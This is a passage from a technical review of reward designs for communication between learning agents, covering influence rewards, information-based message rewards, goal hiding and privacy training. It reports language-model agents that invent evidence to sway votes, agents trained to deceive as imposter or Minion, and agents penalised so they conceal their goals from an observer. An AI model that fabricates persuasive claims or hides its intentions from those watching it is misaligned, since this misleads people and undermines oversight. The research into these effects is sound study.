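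In the first version, some agents were influencers, who acted first, and the rest could see their actions. The second version used a message channel. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' next actions and used these predictions to calculate its influence, so training no longer needed access to the other agents' networks. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training.

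| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from each agent's own predictions | 392 | 588 |

An earlier method that penalised agents for unequal rewards had reached total rewards of 275 and 750, but it required agents to see one another's rewards. Jaques and colleagues also tried the more direct approach of rewarding each agent for the apples the others collected. This also raised the total, but the rewards were very unequal. In Cleanup, no solution with a total above 20 left every agent with a positive score.

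The totals come from five runs of each of the best settings found in a search. In Harvest, the researchers left out any run in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer harvester makes the total misleadingly high.

### The agent that stood still

In one Cleanup run, only the purple agent received the influence reward. The other agents wandered about while they waited for apples to appear, but the purple agent moved only when it was heading for an apple. A nearby yellow agent could not see the apple, but it could tell from the purple agent's movement that there was one in that direction. In another episode, the purple agent turned away from the orchard, and an agent that had been cleaning the river could tell from this that no apples had grown yet.

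The purple agent had no message channel, but its movements carried some information from the start because its ordinary reward sent it towards apples. Random wandering made that information less clear, and the influence reward gave the agent a reason to stop wandering.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions need not be helpful. In a simple test, one agent could either eat apples or open a box in which another agent was trapped. Agents rewarded only for apples never opened the box, while agents given the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes. Opening the box helped the trapped agent, but the reward was for changing that agent's behaviour, which a button that locked it in would also have done.

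The researchers argue that messages are safer. In the second version, the influence reward trained the part of the network that chose symbols, while the environment's reward alone trained the part that chose actions. A listener could therefore ignore any message, and had a reason to respond only if the message helped it collect apples. In Cleanup, the best setting for the symbols was α = 0, so agents learned what to send entirely from how their messages affected others. Influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, which would make sense if listeners responded only to the occasional useful message.

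Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, the agents most influenced by messages tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This supports the argument only weakly, since a combination that trains well may produce both responsive listeners and high scores. The argument also assumes that agents meet repeatedly, so that a sender that lies loses influence over time. Jaques and colleagues point out that this may not hold if agents meet only once.

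### Rewarding the speaker for varying and the listener for reacting

Eccles and colleagues added one term to the speaker's training and another to the listener's. Both are losses, meaning quantities that training reduces. The first encourages positive signalling (messages that depend on what the speaker observes):

L = −λ·H(m) + (H(m | x) − H_target)²

H(m) is the entropy of the speaker's messages across all situations, and λ is a weight. H(m | x) is the entropy of its messages in a given situation x, which includes everything the speaker has observed so far. The first term favours using all the symbols about equally often. The second term keeps the entropy in each situation close to a chosen target.

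A simpler way to encourage informative messages is to maximise the mutual information H(m) − H(m | x). This is largest when the speaker uses all symbols equally often overall but always sends the same one in a given situation. Eccles and colleagues found that this led to poor solutions, and they suggest two reasons. First, the gradient of H(m | x) is infinite at such a policy, which disrupts training. Second, a speaker that has settled on one symbol for a situation can switch to another only by going through a period when its choice has at least 1 bit of entropy. The objective penalises that entropy, so the speaker can get stuck with a bad code.

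A high enough target removes both obstacles. The researchers typically set it to half the maximum entropy. In the digit game, which has 20 symbols, that is about 2.2 bits, which keeps messages random enough for agents to switch symbols easily. That target would also limit the messages to about 2.2 bits of information, but naming one of ten digits takes 3.3. The successful pairs got nearly every sum right, so if they trained with this target, the task reward must have made their messages more precise than the loss favoured.

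The second loss encourages positive listening (behaviour that depends on the messages received):

L = −Σ |π(a | x) − π̄(a | x′)|

The two policies are the listener's with and without the messages, as in the researchers' version of CIC, and the sum is over the listener's actions. To estimate the policy without messages, the researchers ran the listener's network with zeros in place of the messages and trained that output to match the listener's usual behaviour. If Bob opens the left door with probability 0.9 after an A and 0.1 after a B, and opens each door half the time on average, the differences add up to 0.8. If he ignores the symbols, they add up to zero. Training was more stable with plain differences than with the KL divergence.

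Neither loss refers to the task. Alice could satisfy the first by sending information irrelevant to the task, and Bob could satisfy the second by always opening the wrong door. Eccles and colleagues say that most policies that do well on these losses earn little reward. The losses are only meant to get the agents using the channel. In the door game, Alice gains from a clearer code at a rate of 2y, where y is how far Bob follows her symbols, so she gains nothing while he ignores them. If the listening loss pushes y up to 0.3, even arbitrarily, she gains at a rate of 0.6, which gives her a reward signal to learn from.

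The measurements during training fit this explanation. With only the listening loss, the amount an ideal speaker could gain from the current listener rose before the amount an ideal listener could gain from the current speaker. With only the signalling loss, the order was reversed. Each entry in the table gives the share of 50 runs in which useful communication arose.

| Extra term in training | Digit-summing | Treasure Hunt |
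|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening loss | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling loss | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

For Treasure Hunt, a run again counts as successful if it beats every run without a communication channel. The average reward over all runs rose from 12.5 without the losses to 15.1 with both. The agents still often learned a mediocre code. In a typical successful run, the agent that could find the treasure reported on only one tunnel, and its partner had to search the others.

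In both of these games, the agents shared a reward. Eccles and colleagues warn that when agents' interests differ, signalling and listening can each make an agent easier to exploit. For example, the designer of a seller's agent would not want to add a loss that makes it reveal its lowest price.

### Why did the influence reward help in only one of the studies?

Eccles and colleagues also tried rewarding the speaker for its influence on the listener. In the digit-summing task, useful communication arose in none of 50 runs, the same result as with no extra term in the training objective. In Treasure Hunt, the influence reward brought no significant improvement.

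They offer a reason for the first result. Suppose Bob opens the left door after an A and the right door after a B. Alice then has the most influence if she sends each symbol half the time, whether she chooses symbols by tossing a coin or by reporting where the prize is. For a fixed listener, the influence reward therefore gives her no reason to link her symbols to what she knows, so the listener has nothing to learn from. In their experiment, the speaker seemed unable to gain any influence at all, and an influence bonus is of little use to a speaker whose listener ignores every symbol.

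This fits the purple agent well. Its movements were already linked to apples because it was collecting them, so other agents had a reason to watch it before it was rewarded for influence. In the best Cleanup setting for influence through actions, Jaques and colleagues also rewarded the influenced agents for being influenced, which resembles a listening loss. The best Harvest setting did not include this reward.

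Neither point explains why the influence reward worked with messages in Cleanup and Harvest, where the symbols started out meaningless and the listeners got no bonus. The network's layout may have helped. The parts that chose actions and symbols shared a memory layer, and Lowe and colleagues found that such sharing can make messages match actions without any reward for doing so. But the agents in Treasure Hunt also had a shared layer, so sharing can't fully explain the result. The studies also measure success differently. Jaques and colleagues reported results from the best settings found in a search, while Eccles and colleagues counted how many of 50 runs succeeded, which is a harder test for a method that works only occasionally. Eccles and colleagues did not test their losses on Cleanup or Harvest, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

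### Rewarding a message for what it adds

Language-model agents rarely need help to start talking, but it is hard to get them to say what their teammates need, and few training methods reward individual messages for this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, tabulates the ways researchers assign credit. Explicit credit for a single message's contribution is the rarest. The survey also found no principled account of which information agents should exchange.

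*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assigns values to messages in a setting simple enough to allow it. A team of two to four agents has to choose the best of four options. Each option is rated −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes, and the best option has the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings. In 45% of the tasks, the ratings that all the agents see favour a wrong option, and the best option comes out ahead only when the agents pool their other ratings.

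The agents talk in ordinary language, and a parser picks out each rating that they state or ask for. A separate program then takes the ratings available to each agent and calculates the probability that each option is the best, treating all possible completions of the table as equally likely. From these probabilities it computes the team surprisal:

Φ = −Σ log₂ P(y* | K)

The sum is over the agents, y* is the best option, and K is the information available to each agent. An agent that assigns the best option a probability of 1/4 contributes 2 bits, and one that is certain of it contributes none. A statement's value is the amount by which it reduces the total.

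Suppose only one agent has the safety rating of option A, and reporting it raises the probability that each of two teammates assigns to the best option from 1/4 to 1/2. Each teammate's surprisal falls from 2 bits to 1, so the statement is worth 2 bits under CoSIR. A third teammate who already had the rating would add nothing to this value. Listeners normally miss 30% of messages during training, so CoSIR multiplies the value by 0.7. It also deducts 0.01 per statement to discourage repetition, which leaves a reward of 1.39.

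If agents were rewarded for any statement that pointed to the right option, they could earn the reward by inventing a rating that happened to do so. Chen and colleagues therefore reward a statement only if it is true and the speaker has some basis for it, either in its own part of the table or in a report it has received.

| Statement | Reward |
|---|---|
| True, has a basis, and points towards the best option | 70% of its value, minus 0.01 |
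| True, has a basis, but points away from the best option for now | −0.01 |
| False, but faithfully repeated from a teammate | −0.01 |
| Invented, and happens to help | −0.05 |
| Invented, and misleads | −0.05, minus 70% of the harm |

The penalty in the second row is only 0.01, which protects honest agents. The best option may have a poor safety rating, and reporting that rating before the option's better ones would temporarily raise the team's surprisal. An agent that reports it would have scored slightly higher by saying nothing, but it usually can't tell in advance which ratings will raise surprisal.

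Informative ratings earn a positive reward on average. Averaged over all the tables that the program treats as possible, the fall in a listener's surprisal equals the mutual information between the reported rating and the identity of the best option, given what the listener already has. The influence reward is also a mutual information, but between the actions of two agents. The signalling loss concerns the mutual information between the speaker's messages and its own history. CoSIR instead ties the message to the right answer, so it does not reward the speaker for describing irrelevant details.

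CoSIR also avoids the joint exploration problem. The program calculates a sender's reward as if listeners made full use of any report they receive, so the sender earns it even if the real listener, a language model, ignores the report. Listeners earn a separate reward for using information. Before each of its turns and at the end, an agent privately chooses one of four options and adds up the ratings it has for each. Its reward is the probability that its chosen option is best, given its information, plus the share of the four totals that it got right. Neither part depends on the true answer, so an agent that reasons well from misleading evidence can still earn a high score.

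Questions need their own reward because asking for a rating gives nobody any information. CoSIR calculates how much the team's surprisal would fall if the agent that has the rating answered truthfully and everybody heard. It multiplies this by the chance that that agent will get another turn, and caps the value at 2 bits. An agent earns this reward when it asks, even if nobody answers. An agent is penalised 0.10 for asking for a rating that it already has or that nobody has, and for leaving a question unanswered when it could have answered.

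### Is this better than rewarding the team's result?

At each turn in training, the language model writes 16 candidate messages, and the program scores all of them. One chosen at random continues the conversation. The model learns by comparing messages written for the same point in the conversation, and each statement's reward goes to the words that make it. If the reward were for the team's result, a helpful fact and a useless repetition in the same winning conversation would receive the same reward.

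Chen and colleagues trained three models in this way and compared them with the same models trained in the same environment but rewarded only for the team's result. They tested both sets on seven collaboration tasks not used in training. The table shows the sum of the seven scores, each out of 100.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the team's result | Trained with CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.60 | 363.72 | 384.44 |
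| Qwen3-4B | 333.17 | 334.92 | 357.87 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 208.02 | 211.08 | 235.94 |

CoSIR raised the average task score by 3.5 to 4.6 points, while a team reward for the result raised it by 0.2 to 1.6. The clearest gain on a single task was on HiddenBench, where each agent has private facts and the shared facts point to a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B's score there rose from 64.2 to 75.0 with CoSIR and to 67.3 with the team reward. Gemma scored slightly higher on this task with the team reward (41.2) than with CoSIR (40.0). Scores on single tasks often varied by several points between the four test runs, so the averages are more reliable than most of the single-task comparisons.

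The comparison does not show which feature of CoSIR matters most. CoSIR bases its rewards on information, but it also gives them far more often, because it scores every candidate message while the team reward comes once per conversation. A frequent reward with no rule against making up information might have done as well on these tests.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, found further evidence that rewarding agents for the result is a poor way to teach them conversation. They trained one player in each of several games in which some players have secret roles, and gave it a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training and then fell to about 0.38. Most of the other games showed little lasting improvement. One exception was the Assassin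 in Avalon, which improved steadily. The Assassin's side can still win at the end if the Assassin correctly names the player called Merlin. Its result depends heavily on that one decision, so the reward for winning is a good indication of whether the decision was right. The trained Assassin said very little before making that decision.

### More facts, but just as many complaints of withholding

After CoSIR training, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts on HiddenBench, up from 68.5%. The share they disclosed in their first message, when teammates could still use them, rose from 61.1% to 69.0%. The smaller models shared less before training, with Qwen3-4B rising from 24.5% to 33.9% and Gemma from 9.9% to 15.3%.

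In one HiddenBench case, four agents had to choose a warehouse for relief supplies after a storm. They all knew that Central Depot was near a highway and had modern loading equipment. Each also had one private fact: Bayview had lost half its roof, flooding threatened Central's foundations, Central's backup generator was wrecked, and only Hilltop had a full staff. Before training, two agents never mentioned their facts, and all four chose Bayview. After training, those two agents shared their facts in the first round, and the team correctly chose Hilltop.

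Training did not reduce information withholding by another measure. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini check conversations from three of the tasks, pooled across all three models, for common kinds of failure. It found information withholding in 18.5% of conversations before training and 18.7% after. This is compatible with the improvement in disclosure, because the disclosure figure counts individual facts, while GPT-5 mini gives one verdict on a whole conversation. A team that shares three facts where it used to share two may still be withholding a fourth. The pooled figure also includes MathChat, where one model works on a problem with the help of a tool-running assistant and private facts matter less.

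The judge found that agents ignored teammates' input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%, and went ahead without asking for clarification they needed in 32.0%, down from 36.4%. Part of CoSIR's benefit therefore seems to come from listening and asking.

### Rewarding whatever convinces

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded messages by their effect on listeners' beliefs, without checking whether the speaker was telling the truth. They used a version of Among Us in which four crewmates do chores in a small grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When somebody finds a body, the players talk and then vote to eject a suspect. Crewmates win by finishing the chores or ejecting the imposter.

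Between messages, the environment asks each surviving crewmate whom it would vote for. A listening loss trains crewmates to give the imposter's true identity a high probability. The speaking reward is the change in the crewmates' belief in the right answer:

reward = B_after − B_before

where B is the sum of the probabilities that the surviving crewmates give to the true imposter. If a message moves two of them from 1/4 to 1/2, it earns 0.5. Team surprisal would value the same change at 2 bits. The two scales differ most when a listener is confidently wrong. Moving it from 1% to 2% is worth 0.01 on the first scale and a full bit on the second.

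The untrained model won fewer than 20% of its games. Training on results alone improved this considerably, but the crewmates lost any skill they had started with at identifying the imposter and voted for everybody with equal probability. Adding the listening loss produced a large further gain, and adding the speaking reward produced a relatively small one. With both, crewmates won twice as often as with training on results alone. The speaking reward had less to improve because the untrained model could already write sentences, and crewmates trained only to listen often shared their suspicions anyway.

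The trained crewmates often invented evidence, saying whatever was most likely to get the others to vote for the right player. The speaking reward encourages this, because a false sighting that turns votes against the real imposter earns as much as a true one. Sarkar and colleagues consider the habit potentially dangerous outside the game and name truthfulness as an important goal for future work. CoSIR's rule that a statement must have a basis targets the same problem. The Among Us environment records what each player has seen, so a similar check seems possible there, although it would have to handle much looser language than ratings in a table.

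When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes learned to send a blank line on their turns, so that only the imposter spoke, and then to vote against whoever had spoken. This convention won nearly every game against the first imposters, but it would fail against an imposter that knew it. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by giving one crewmate a fixed policy, so that crewmate could not learn a private code with the others.

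Imposters received the speaking reward with its sign reversed, so they gained by lowering the crewmates' belief in the truth. They learned to accuse others in the same style as the crewmates, who sometimes believed the accusations. After the two sides had trained against each other for several rounds, crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games.

Zhang and colleagues trained deception even more directly. In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes. They rewarded the Minion when the other players voted for an innocent player it had chosen. For DeepSeek-7B, the rate at which votes went to the chosen target rose by 28.7%, and the werewolf side's win rate rose by 48.0%. For Qwen3-4B, the increases were only 2.1% and 4.1%. Rewarding influence works for a dishonest agent as well as for an honest one as long as the listeners don't adapt, and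 the other players in this experiment were fixed.

Influence can also be harmful when the speaker is honest but wrong. In a separate test without training, Zhang and colleagues prompted the honest side in Werewolf to plan how to sway the others. Qwen3-4B's win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When the prompt also told the agents to work out each player's role, the win rate rose to 34%.

### Which messages earn a reward?

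Suppose Alice and Bob are a team again, with a prize behind one of two equally likely doors. The table shows whether Alice gets each kind of reward in four cases. In the first three, she knows where the prize is. In the fourth, she doesn't know, but she claims to have seen it and happens to be right.

| What the designer rewards | True report, Bob follows it | True report, Bob ignores it | Random symbol, Bob follows it | Lucky invention, Bob follows it |
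|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's result | Yes | No | Not on average | Yes |
| Messages that depend on what the speaker knows (Eccles and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Influence (Jaques and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Listeners' belief in the right answer (Sarkar and colleagues) | Yes | No | Not on average | Yes |
| Value of facts that have a basis (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not on average | No |

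The second column matters most early in training. A reward that Alice gets for a true report even before Bob has learned to use it can get her to start reporting. With the other rewards, she gains nothing from reporting until he has learned. The last column matters once the agents communicate well, because Bob is then likely to believe a report that Alice made up.

The rewards also differ in what the designer must be able to observe. The signalling loss requires only the speaker's policy. The influence reward requires the listener's policy, or a good model of it. Rewarding belief in the right answer requires both the answer and the listeners' beliefs. CoSIR requires the answer and a record of every fact each agent has received. Chen and colleagues note that open-ended tasks rarely have such a record. They trained their models on tasks that do and relied on the learned habits transferring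 to tasks that don't. The gain of about four points per task is the best evidence so far that the habits transfer.

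## How can an agent be trained to hide or reveal what it knows?

Most of the rewards in the previous section require a listener, or at least a good model of one. A designer may have neither, because practising against real people or competitors can be costly or dangerous. Strouse and colleagues therefore trained Alice on her own, before she met Bob. The designer only had to decide in advance whether Bob would be a friend or a rival.

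### Training Alice without Bob

As before, only Alice observes the episode's goal, such as which door has the prize. She trains on the objective from the first section:

J = E[r] + β · I

Here E[r] is the expected reward she earns by herself. The information term, I, rewards her for revealing the goal if β is positive and penalises her for it if β is negative. The designer wants her to do well in the later game with Bob, and uses J as a stand-in for that.

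Strouse and colleagues tried two versions of I. The first is the action information, which is the mutual information between Alice's action and the goal, given the state she is in. Her policy for goal g is π_g(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. Averaging over the goals gives what they call the base policy:

π₀(a | s) = Σ ρ(g) π_g(a | s)

Here ρ(g) is the probability that the environment draws goal g. The base policy is the habit described in the first section, which ignores the goal. The action information is then the average, over goals and the states Alice visits, of

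KL( π_g(a | s) ‖ π₀(a | s) )

To estimate it, the training procedure runs an episode, computes this KL divergence at every step, and averages.

A change in Alice's policy can affect this average in two ways. It can change how differently she acts in a given state depending on the goal, and it can change how often she reaches states where she acts differently. The update at each step has a term for each:

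A · ∇ log π_g(a | s) + β · ∇ KL( π_g ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the ordinary policy-gradient update, with the reward at every step changed to r + β · KL. A is the amount by which the total modified reward from this step onwards exceeded its predicted value. When β is negative, moving towards a place where Alice would have to show her intentions lowers that total, so she learns to avoid the place or delay going there. The second term changes what she reveals in her current state. Neither term requires a model of the environment or of Bob.

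A 2017 method by Teh and colleagues, which helps an agent transfer skills between tasks, lacks the second term but also keeps the policies for different goals close to a common one. In effect it trains agents to hide their goals, although its designers had no observer in mind.

### Positions instead of actions

The second version is the state information, the mutual information between the goal and the states Alice visits. It is the average of

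log₂ [ p(s | g) / p(s) ]

where p(s | g) is how often she is in state s when the goal is g, and p(s) is how often she is there overall. With two equally likely doors, a square that she visits only when the prize is on the left has a ratio of 2, so being there counts as 1 bit.

This version is harder to train on, because the procedure has to count visits to every state for every goal. The update also needs an extra term, which adjusts Alice's policies for the other goals. If she is rewarded for revealing her goal, for example, this term makes her less likely to visit the current square when she has a different goal. With continuous positions, the procedure would have to estimate density instead of counting visits.

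State information is the better choice when Bob can see where Alice is but not what she does, as with a robot arm whose joint forces are invisible. Suppose Alice stands beside a wall. If she pushes against it when the prize is on the left and stands still when it is on the right, her action carries 1 bit about the prize, but her position is the same in both cases. If she were rewarded for action information, she could collect that reward this way without telling Bob anything.

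To hide the goal, it is safer to penalise action information than state information. If Alice's actions never depend on the goal, her positions can't either, provided that her starting point and the environment's response to her actions don't. But her actions can reveal the goal even when the state information is zero. Suppose she walks round a courtyard from a random starting point, clockwise when the prize is on the left and anticlockwise when it is on the right. She visits every square equally often in both cases, so the state information is zero, but anyone who sees two successive positions can work out the goal. Strouse and colleagues write that zero state information would make it impossible to guess the goal from Alice's states, but this is true only for an observer who sees her at a single moment.

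### What Alice learned

The first test was a five-by-five grid with one goal in the top left corner and the other in the top right. Reaching the correct corner gave a reward of 1, and reaching the wrong one gave −1. Alice started on a random square. After training her, Strouse and colleagues froze her policy and trained Bob, who had to infer the goal by watching her. His small recurrent network carried a single number from step to step, which served as his running guess about the goal.

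With β = 0.025, Alice signalled the goal with her first move, generally by going left for the left corner and right for the right one. With β = −0.025, she went up as far as she could and turned only when she had to. Both kinds of route take six moves from the middle of the bottom row to either corner, but Alice gives Bob six moves' notice when she reveals her goal and only two when she hides it. Without the information term, she mixed the two kinds of route at random.

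Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she revealed it, and Alice got there before him more often, by a similar margin. Results without the information term fell in between, closer to those for revealing. Regularising with state information produced much the same policies, because in this grid a different action nearly always leads to a different square.

In the second game, Alice and Bob each had to pick up a key before they could open one of two doors, and Bob started closer to the doors. Alice had one key for each door, so walking towards either key revealed her goal. She could hide it by taking a longer route to a master key that opened both doors. With β at 0 or 0.25, she always took the shortest route, and Bob beat or tied with her in nearly every episode. With β = −0.25, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. In those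 runs, Bob beat or tied with her in far fewer than half of the episodes.

So the penalty can teach an agent to give up some reward for secrecy, but not reliably, since in the other half of the runs the same β left Alice on the short, revealing route. Strouse and colleagues cite a proof by Tsitsiklis and Xu (2018) that, under fairly strong assumptions, an agent can make its goal harder to predict only by taking longer to reach it. It is an open question whether training with an information penalty achieves the best possible trade-off.

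The researchers trained five Alices of each kind on the grid and ten Bobs for each Alice, then scored each Alice against the best of her ten Bobs. Using the best Bob makes the test of hiding demanding, as it should be when a rival may be highly capable, but it makes the test of revealing generous, because a designer would also want to know how much an average partner learns. All the Bobs had the same kind of network, so even the best of ten may be much weaker than a determined observer. Results also varied much more when Alice hid her goal, which the researchers took as a sign that hiding makes training harder. Some of Bob's delay may therefore reflect poor training rather than missing information.

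### Why the penalty is safer than the bonus

There is a small gap between the quantity that Strouse and colleagues define and the one their algorithm computes. The base policy weights each goal by how often it occurs overall. But once Alice has moved, her position may already have made one goal likelier than the other. The exact mutual information would use a different average policy, π̄(a | s), which weights each goal by its probability given that she is in state s. The two are related by

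average KL term = I(A; G | S) + average of KL( π̄ ‖ π₀ )

The last part is never negative, so the algorithm can overstate what Alice's actions reveal but cannot understate it.

Suppose Alice is in a corridor with a door three steps away on either side, and she walks straight to the one with the prize. Bob can tell which door it is from her first step, so he learns nothing new from the next two. The algorithm still counts 1 bit for each step, as long as her policy for the other door would have her turn round. Its total is 3 bits, although the prize's location is only 1 bit of information.

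When the designer wants Alice to hide the goal, this error is safe. The sum of the KL terms over an episode is at least as large as the information in her whole path, so a sum of zero means that even a Bob with a perfect memory has learned nothing. (Discounting weakens this limit when the sum is above zero, because later steps count for less.) The error is also useful on the grid. Starting from the middle of the bottom row, Alice reveals exactly 1 bit by the time she reaches her corner, whichever route she takes, so an exact measure of the total would give her no reason to delay turning. But the algorithm counts up to 6 bits if she sets off sideways for both goals, and only 2 if she goes up first. In effect, it penalises her for each step on which Bob already knows the goal. Discounting also favours delay, because a later penalty counts for less.

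When the designer wants Alice to reveal the goal, the same error means rewarding her for information that Bob already has, which can make her delay. Strouse and colleagues discounted reward by a factor of 0.8 per step. If Alice is beside the correct door, waiting one step reduces the value of reaching the goal by 0.2 but gives her one more bonus. Once the bonus exceeds 0.25 per step, she gets more reward by staying outside and signalling than by going in. On the grid, the bonus was at most 0.025 per step. In the key game, it could reach the 0.25 threshold, although Alice still took the shortest route.

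Bob's abilities also matter more for revealing, because a high figure helps only an observer who can decode it. The bonus rewards any difference between Alice's policies, even an arbitrary one such as going up for one goal and right for the other. Bob had 200,000 training steps to learn her habits, which a person meeting her for the first time would not have.

### Adding noise to messages

A second way to withhold information is to let the agent communicate but blur what it sends. Zhao, Ze and colleagues (2023), in *DPMAC*, did this with differential privacy, a standard that statisticians use to publish totals without exposing individuals. A random procedure f is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two inputs D and D′ that differ in one entry and any set S of possible outputs,

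Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If δ is zero, no output can shift an observer's odds between D and D′ by more than a factor of e^ε, whatever the observer knew beforehand. A smaller ε therefore means more privacy. A positive δ allows a small chance of a larger leak.

The simplest such procedure is randomised response. Alice has a secret bit. With probability p she sends the result of a coin toss, and otherwise she sends the bit. Setting p = 2/(e^ε + 1) gives a guarantee of ε with δ = 0. The table shows the effect on a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

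| ε | How often the bit she sends is correct | Information it carries (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 0.00002 |

The first row is the Alice who steps towards the prize nine times in ten. Mutual information and differential privacy do not always agree as closely as they do here, because mutual information is an average. An Alice who tosses a coin in 99% of episodes and announces the prize's location in the other 1% reveals only 0.01 bits on average. Differential privacy would rule this out for any ε unless δ were at least 0.01, and Zhao and colleagues set δ to 0.0001.

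Noise can hide each agent's information and still let a group coordinate. Suppose an agent wants to know how many of 100 others have a 1, and each of them answers using randomised response with ε = 1. If 80 have a 1, the agent will receive about 64 ones on average. If it knows p, it can correct for the noise and get an estimate that is right on average and typically off by about 10, while still learning little about any one of them.

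DPMAC applies the idea to neural networks. Each agent's network produces a partly random list of numbers as its message, and the algorithm adds more noise before sending it. Because this noise is present throughout training, the sender can learn to compensate by reducing its own randomness, and the receiver can learn to read noisy messages. Each agent protects its own messages, so the agents don't have to trust a central party with the originals.

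The guarantee compares two histories of an agent that differ in a single step, so it gives weaker protection to a secret that influences many steps, such as the goal of an episode. It also covers only the messages sent at one step. Giving the same guarantee for an episode of T steps requires T times the noise variance. When ε is small, cutting it by a factor of ten to make privacy stricter requires about a hundred times the variance. Like any limit on messages, the guarantee does not cover what an agent's visible actions reveal.

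Zhao and colleagues tested DPMAC on three simulated tasks, two involving navigation and one in which predators chase prey. They compared it with agents that could not communicate and with two earlier communication methods, to which they added the same amount of noise. At ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, the earlier methods did worse than the agents that could not communicate. DPMAC usually lost only a little performance and did at least as well as those agents. At ε = 0.01, it still did well on the navigation tasks but clearly worse on the chase.

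The good results at ε = 0.01 may be due more to the tasks than to the method. A message that private can convey very little about the step it protects, so agents that do well with it may hardly need messages. Replacing each message with one from a different episode would have helped to settle this.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that teammates who value privacy no longer have identical interests. In their two-player version of the counting game, each agent's best amount of noise is a fixed total minus the other agent's noise. If that total is the same for both, any split of it is an equilibrium, including one that gives a single agent all the privacy.

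Recent work suggests that how much noise harms performance depends on the setting. *Can Inherent Communication Noise Guarantee Privacy in Distributed Cooperative Control?* (Ma, Spurgeon and colleagues, 2026) proves that noise already present in a channel can be enough to guarantee differential privacy while the agents' tracking error stays bounded and converges. The agents are simple linear controllers, not learned policies. For language-model agents that share internal states, *LCGuard* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the amount of noise as the system runs, and notes that it often reduces accuracy and helpfulness because the noise damages useful as well as private content.

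### Rewarding a model for disclosing only what the task needs

A personal assistant has to state some facts exactly and leave others out, but noise blurs everything in a message. The central idea of contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, is that whether a fact is appropriate to share depends on who is sending it, to whom, about whom and for what purpose. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training reward in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*.

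Lan's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), describes the method in detail. GPT-4 wrote a few hundred artificial tasks, each with a mixture of facts that the task requires and facts that the assistant should withhold. In one, Sophia wants to book a restaurant for a private event. The assistant has her name, the date and the number of guests, but also a bank reference and notes on her diabetes. The model first reasons in writing about whether each fact is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate to share. It then writes the message and receives

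R = (share of required facts included) − (share of restricted facts included)

or −1 if it breaks the required format. A program checks for each fact by searching the message for a keyword. With three required facts and two restricted ones, the rewards are as follows.

| What the message includes | Reward |
|---|---|
| None of the facts | 0 |
| All the required facts and nothing else | 1 |
| All the required facts and the diabetes | 0.5 |
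| Everything | 0 |

The model earns the same reward for saying nothing as for saying everything, so it can earn more only by distinguishing between the facts. The next table gives results on held-out tasks before and after training, in percent.

| Model | All required facts | No restricted facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 → 67.2 | 46.9 → 75.0 | 29.7 → 48.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3 → 82.8 | 38.8 → 89.1 | 24.5 → 73.4 |
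| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3 → 79.7 | 61.9 → 79.7 | 38.1 → 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.2 → 64.1 | 51.6 → 78.1 | 37.5 → 50.0 |

Training usually made the models' messages both more discreet and more complete, but it doesn't guarantee this. Even after training, Qwen2.5-7B got fewer than half of the messages entirely right.

The training also reduced leaks on PrivacyLens, a separate test in which models use tools on a person's behalf. Qwen2.5-7B leaked sensitive information in 52.4% of its helpful responses before training, 45.7% when prompted to reason about contextual integrity, and 33.9% after reinforcement learning. Its helpfulness score hardly changed, from 1.99 to 2.08 out of 3. In a test where the model had to summarise a meeting without mentioning a secret, the share of summaries that leaked it fell from 80% to 30%, while the share that omitted something important rose from 10% to 15%.

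A designer can adjust how cautious the model is by changing the relative weights of the reward's two parts, one for including required facts and one for leaving out restricted facts. When required facts counted four times as much as restricted ones, 71.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's messages contained no restricted facts and 71.9% contained every required fact. With the weights reversed, the figures were 82.8% and 68.8%. Results did not change steadily across the settings in between, which is unsurprising with only 73 test tasks.

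### Better judgement, or just saying less?

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) retrained three newer models with the keyword reward and found a worse trade-off. They tested the models on 200 scenarios in which an agent has read emails, calendars and stored memories before writing a message. Two language models judged whether each message leaked something sensitive or omitted something the task needed. To calibrate these judges, the researchers showed them how people had judged other messages for the same scenario.

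Tamber and colleagues also tried their own reward. For each training scenario, people had compared two sample messages, marked any leaks and omissions, and explained their choice. During training, a frozen copy of the model used these comments to compare new messages with each other. They also penalised very short messages, because a model could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost nothing. The table shows the percentage of messages with each fault for two of the models.

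| Model | Training | Leaks | Omits | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
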